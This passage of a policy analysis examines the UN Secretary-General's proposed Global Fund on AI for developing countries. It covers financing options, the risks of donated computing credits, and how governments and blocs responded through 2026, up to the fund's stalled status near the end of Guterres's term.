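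Velasco and colleagues agree that complicated financing is often wasteful before the basics exist, but they assess data, algorithms and computing power separately, whereas Guterres puts a whole country in one tier. Separate assessments are more useful for deciding what to finance, because a country can be at an early stage in one area and further along in another. A government with good digital health records but no data centre might be ready for a contract that pays a company to improve the data, while still needing grants or public loans for computing. Their example is India's digital identity system, which combined private finance from suppliers with World Bank loans that paid out only after it met targets for data quality. They present their framework as a proposal that still needs testing, and the example comes from a country well above tier 0.

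Kerimi (2025) is more ambitious about the early stages in *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low-and Middle-Income Countries (LMICs)*, a policy brief for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. Kerimi asks whether there is "a market in the gap" and argues that public money should help create one. A public fund could, for example, commit in advance to buy a certain amount of computing power at an agreed price, so that a company could build the facility knowing it had a customer.

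This addresses the lack of demand, which protection against losses does not. It is still a subsidy, because the fund would have to pay for the computing even if local researchers and ministries did not use it. A long commitment could also leave the fund paying the original price for outdated machines. It would work best with a short contract, or one that specified a useful service instead of a particular chip and let the price fall over time.

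### A platform that holds no money

Guterres expects other organisations to keep paying for AI projects whatever happens to the fund, and he is concerned that they will duplicate one another's work. His coordination platform would bring them together but would not fund projects itself. Funders could agree on common principles, meet quarterly to share their plans, and use the same measures of success. The platform could also help governments describe what they need, present promising projects to investors, assess whether projects are likely to work, and evaluate the results.

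A quarterly meeting would cost little and could prevent waste, such as two donors paying for the same data set in neighbouring countries. It would be useful even if governments never created the fund. But each funder would keep full control of its own money, so if the platform showed that dozens of vulnerable countries outside Africa had no support, no one would have to provide it. Guterres writes that similar platforms have proved useful in climate and health and that funders are increasingly interested, but he names neither the platforms nor the funders.

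He also gives the platform roles that could conflict. If its staff helped a government write a proposal, recommended the project to funders and later evaluated it, they would be judging their own advice. Using independent evaluators would avoid this but add some cost.

### Donated services and dependence on suppliers

The same arrangement could match in-kind contributions with countries that ask for them. A cloud company might offer credits for using its servers, while a university might offer courses or data. Guterres suggests that companies could provide services at cost or below the market price, and in return gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A service at cost is closer to a discount than a donation, and the company would hope to gain future customers.

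In-kind contributions are also hard to value. Computing credits with a list price of $1 million may cost the company much less, especially if it has unused machines. The company could then claim to have provided a large share of the funding while spending little. Kerimi proposes that the G20 set standards for valuing data, computing power and experts' time, so that funds can count them fairly.

Guterres offers four examples to show that non-financial support works. The most striking is a course on AI governance for officials, run by the German Agency for International Cooperation. He writes that over 87 per cent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months", and that this demonstrates that such support is effective. He gives no source for the figure and doesn't say how many people graduated or which countries they came from.

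The claim is hard to believe as he words it. Individual officials don't implement a national strategy, which takes several ministries, a budget and usually more than 18 months. Perhaps the graduates worked on some part of one. Governments that were already preparing a strategy would have been the most likely to send officials on the course, so even an accurate figure wouldn't show that the training led to implementation. A fair test would compare these governments with similar ones that sent nobody.

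The other examples include fewer details that can be checked. UK Biobank gives 30,000 researchers access to health data, which is good evidence that shared data can be valuable, but Guterres doesn't say how many of them work in countries with little AI capacity. For Possible, a health organisation in Nepal, he describes training, open-source medical records and donated equipment without giving any results for patients. For the AI Skills Coalition, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, he reports 50 partners but not how many people have learned from it. All four examples also need money for staff and upkeep, so they can't show that in-kind donations would be enough by themselves.

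Donated computing credits can also make recipients dependent on one company. A health ministry might use free credits to store its records and build a diagnostic service with that company's tools. When the credits ran out, it would have to pay the normal price or move, which could mean transferring the data, rewriting the software and retraining the staff. The more successful the service was, the harder it would be to switch off. Kerimi adds that if all the money goes to large cloud companies, little will remain for local firms and institutions.

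Still, credits suit a country that is only experimenting. It can try several uses without building a data centre, and the supplier has to replace ageing machines. The country would be safer if it kept copies of its data in standard formats, used open models where it could, and knew beforehand what the service would cost without the credits.

Velasco and colleagues suggest stronger protections, including competitive bidding, price audits, publication of contracts within 72 hours and a 25 per cent cap on any one vendor. The cap would require at least four suppliers, which would be more workable across a whole international programme than for what might be a very modest project in one small country. They also mention leases that let a country eventually own its chips, though the chips may be out of date by then. The Center for Global Development asks whether contracts based on benchmarks (standard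 performance tests) could let governments change suppliers more easily, and whether benchmarks change too quickly to be a good basis for a contract.

National centres could help countries judge such offers. Guterres invites governments to consider creating centres for exchange and cooperation and linking them in a UN-supported network, which was later created. Universities, companies and governments could provide training, data and computing through the centres, and experienced staff at one centre could help a ministry in another country compare suppliers before it accepted free credits. But Guterres proposes no budget for this, so the governments most likely to offer a centre are those that can already afford one. Countries in tier 0 would depend on how much time and computing power those centres chose to share.

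## How governments responded and what followed

The General Assembly had about two months to consider the Secretary-General's report before its 79th session ended in early September 2025. It is unclear whether governments debated it. IISD (2025), a policy institute that follows UN negotiations, mentions only that the report was "presented to the public" during the next session. Over the following months, governments said a great deal about AI and the needs of developing countries but made few public statements about the fund itself.

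### August 2025: a panel and a dialogue

On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had called for alongside the financing options. The 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarise the research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), mentions neither Guterres's report nor the fund.

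The Assembly asked states, companies and foundations for voluntary contributions, but only to support the panel and the dialogue, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel. It wanted the UN to staff both "within existing resources". Capacity gaps were one of the dialogue's seven themes, and on that theme the Assembly pointed to "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms".

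The report's absence from the resolution doesn't amount to a rejection of the fund. The negotiators were settling how the panel and the dialogue would work, and the financing options were a separate task under the Compact. But the resolution covers both capacity gaps and voluntary contributions, so it could reasonably have mentioned a report from eight weeks earlier.

Developing countries and the European Union explained their positions after the adoption without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries. He said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", but no one should read this as a compromise on its core priorities, notably strong capacity-building and a real part in AI processes. He argued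 that AI would bring its benefits only under rules that gave countries fair access and kept the divides from widening.

Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to more than governments. The EU also expected the panel and the dialogue themselves to build countries' capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences".

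The two blocs seem to have meant different things by capacity-building. A ministry in a tier 0 country could learn from a yearly summary of the science, but it would still have no servers and no money to hire a data engineer. The EU's kind of capacity-building is cheap and useful, but it leaves most of what Guterres calls the minimum capacity unfunded. The UN's account of the meeting does not record either bloc asking for the fund or opposing it.

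The United States' complaint about duplication at the same meeting concerned a resolution on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and had nothing to do with AI.

### December 2025: a survey of existing work

The Assembly returned to the subject on 17 December 2025, in a 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's long-running process on internet access and digital development. In resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments encouraged partnerships to offer training, open models, open data and computing power. They also asked the UN agencies' joint working group on AI to map the UN's existing capacity-building, find the gaps and address them. They suggested, among other things, research programmes and a fellowship for government officials.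 The working group was to report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026.

The four paragraphs on AI don't mention a fund. They repeat August's phrase about existing mechanisms almost word for word.

Elsewhere in the resolution, the Assembly invited the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, to set up an internal task force on financing digital development in poorer countries. The task force is to assess the gaps, make "concrete recommendations" and monitor financial commitments, again within existing resources. It reports in 2027 to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, an intergovernmental UN body. It could recommend a fund for AI, but it covers all digital development, so AI will have to compete with broadband and other needs.

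The Assembly came close to Guterres's argument on one point, crediting development banks and public money with helping to bring networks to areas "considered commercially unviable" and calling for public as well as private investment. It also showed that it could make a lasting commitment. In the same resolution, it made the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, permanent and called for it to have appropriate staff and resources, though such a forum costs very little compared with a $1 billion fund.

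Mapping what exists before paying for more is a reasonable answer to the worry about duplication, which goes back to the Compact negotiations. Donors have the most reason to share that worry because they would pay for any overlap. Plenty of training is already available. At a July 2026 session of the Global Dialogue, recorded in the United Nations' machine transcript *Bridging AI divides* (2026), the head of UNESCO said the agency had provided training and tools for more than 50,000 civil servants and court officials. Interpol described a free online course on responsible AI for police forces. A fund that paid for another general course of this kind might not add much.

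The concern about duplication is much stronger for training than for computing power. At the same session, a network of academic institutions backed by the Swiss and Finnish governments described how it matches researchers who need computing with institutions that have it. African researchers who were building AI weather forecasts for farmers didn't have enough, so the network connected them to Swiss supercomputing centres. When it offered UN organisations a similar service, demand overwhelmed it. A fund could address a good part of the concern about duplication by leaving basic courses to others.

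### February 2026: the $3 billion target

Guterres began campaigning publicly for the fund at the India-AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," he said, according to the United Nations (2026). His report had given that figure as the top of a range. He added that the target was less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

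A company with revenue above $300 billion would pay more than $150 million a year if it gave 0.05 per cent of its revenue, the higher rate that Guterres had suggested for technology transactions. Five such companies would give more than $3 billion in four years. The industry could afford this, but no company had promised any of it, and the poor record of voluntary levies is a reason for doubt.

The UN's account of the speech describes the call for a fund as "encouraged by the General Assembly". The most likely basis is paragraph 63 of the Compact, where the Assembly only asked the Secretary-General to take the idea of a fund into account. Neither resolution 79/325 nor the AI section of resolution 80/173 goes further.

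Guterres's proposed network of national centres drew more support. In New Delhi he said he was pleased that member states had responded to his call to form it. By July more than 20 countries, a little over a tenth of the UN's members, had nominated centres to what is now the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. These nominations are the clearest sign of government support for anything in the 2025 report. They are also the easiest kind of support to give, because a government that nominates a centre it already runs doesn't have to send money abroad or let a committee decide how to spend it.

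### July 2026: a promise of recommendations

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. In the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*.

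Guterres asked for money in his opening speech. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he says that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025 and calls public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. He told member states to "back the Fund" and said he would "shortly submit" recommendations for it to the Assembly. He took a firmer position than a year earlier, when he had offered the fund as one option among several, but he didn't repeat the $3 billion figure.

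The acting head of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, presented some of the evidence that the 2025 report lacked at the Geneva session on AI divides. He said the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Yet the least developed and lower-middle-income countries attracted only 10 per cent of investment in strategic sectors, which include AI, semiconductors, critical minerals and clean energy, half their share in other industries. He said this was because a data centre needs reliable power, water, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data in the same place, and investors go elsewhere if any of these is missing.

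This supports the developing countries' case for public money better than a count of national strategies does. A private investor in a data centre can't easily fix the country's electricity supply too, and has little reason to pay for training that benefits other employers. But the figures cover much more than AI and include countries well above tier 0, such as India, so they don't show how little reaches the poorest countries.

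Governments at the session asked for different kinds of help. South Africa supported "investment mechanisms" that would let more countries take part in the AI economy, but did not name the UN fund. Lesotho's deputy minister said that data was a greater barrier than computing power, because public records were scattered and unstructured, and that a lack of skills was the next barrier. He added that networks covered the whole country but only half the people had internet access. If Lesotho is typical, a fund that spent most of its money on chips would not address the main barrier.

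Japan described its own programmes for training engineers, officials and teachers in South-East Asia and Africa. A donor with such programmes might see a pooled fund as a rival or as a useful partner, and Japan did not indicate which. El Salvador had dealt directly with companies. Its vice-president said that the government had an agreement with Google for classroom software and free use of xAI's system as a tutor for every state-school pupil. This approach was quick and needed no international fund, but it carries a risk of dependence, as any donated service does.

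The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, gave the fund its most direct support at the Geneva dialogue. In its statement, it called for more financing for AI infrastructure, "including through the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI" (South Centre, 2026). It also wanted developing countries to control how others mine their national data and to share fairly in the benefits.

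### China's offer

Eleven days after the Geneva speech, Guterres told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that he would "soon" put forward his recommendations for the fund (United Nations, *Secretary-General*, 2026). He also asked for full support for the fund and the network. China was one of the countries that had nominated a centre.

China has a strong record of backing capacity-building at the UN. Guterres credited China with helping to advance the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which governments adopted by consensus. He also called its open-source strategy "an enormous global success". Open models matter a good deal to countries with little money because their engineers can adapt an existing model to a local language instead of training one from scratch.

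China was also setting up its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guterres had come partly to witness the signing of its founding agreement. He described WAICO as a natural development of the AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in 2023.

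WAICO might add to the help that poorer countries receive, and Guterres clearly hoped to have China as a partner in both WAICO and the fund. But a government that can offer training and computing through an organisation it founded has less need of a UN fund in which it would share control with other donors. Guterres didn't say in his Shanghai speech that China had agreed to contribute to the fund, but that doesn't mean China had refused.

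### September 2026: the fund in a crowded debate

The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, released their summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They listed four areas of emerging convergence. On the AI divide, according to the United Nations page on the summary, they called "sustained investment" essential, along with cooperation, partnerships and access to technology. They also stressed that countries need capacity as well as access. None of the four areas includes a fund or a sum of money, so almost any government could agree to "sustained investment", even if it expected others to provide the money.

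AI then dominated the Assembly's annual debate of world leaders. It came up in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five four years before, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected positions from outside the main AI powers, and Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) covered the American and French speeches. Between them they show how many subjects were competing for attention that week:

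| Country | Position in New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| DR Congo | Backed a proposed capacity-building fund and the Global Dialogue |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access for developing countries |
| South Korea | A Global AI Hub, so that no country misses the basic benefits of AI |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models; AI as part of its partnerships with the global South |
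| Pakistan | Slowing the most advanced AI must not let a few countries or companies control access |
| Barbados | Rules that every state has had the chance to shape |
| France | Computing power, language models and an AI industry in every region |
| United States | No "globalist scheme" to control AI |

Only the prime minister of DR Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, appears in these accounts as a supporter of a fund. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including her country's cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister made a similar link and wanted more of the minerals to be processed in Africa. They seem to be arguing that Africa already supplies materials the AI industry depends on and should get more in return. This is a stronger argument than an appeal to charity, and it could interest companies that worry about their supplies. Still, DR Congo is one of the least developed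 countries and would expect to receive money from the fund, while Guterres needed a government willing to contribute.

The United States objected to global governance of AI. President Donald Trump said the country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council on 23 September that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Neither remark was directed at the fund. A voluntary fund for training and computing wouldn't regulate American companies or cost the United States anything unless it chose to contribute. A government could oppose global rules for AI and still support such a fund, or at least ignore it, without contradicting itself.

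The two issues could become harder to separate if the fund grew. An American official who read the High-level Advisory Body's hope for common governance templates might well see it as the start of the drift that Kratsios warned about. Washington would find the fund easier to accept if its grants carried no regulatory conditions, although some supporters would consider that a loss.

### Missing recommendations and a new Secretary-General

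Searches up to early December 2026 found no published version of the recommendations Guterres had promised in July, no Assembly action on them, and no pledge to the fund from any government, company or foundation. He may still have sent the recommendations, since a document can reach the Assembly without attracting attention. A large pledge would be harder to miss, since donors usually like to announce them.

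Guterres had little time left to follow up himself. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 after ten years, and the public contest to succeed him began in April with four candidates (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The next Secretary-General could take up the fund but would have no clear duty to do so, since the UN considers the Assembly's 2024 request complete.

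Governments will have several chances to return to the subject in 2027. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, and its co-chairs are responsible for seeking common understandings on priorities for AI governance. ITU's task force on digital financing is due to report the same year. Both could inform the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments may also decide at that session whether the panel and the dialogue should continue.
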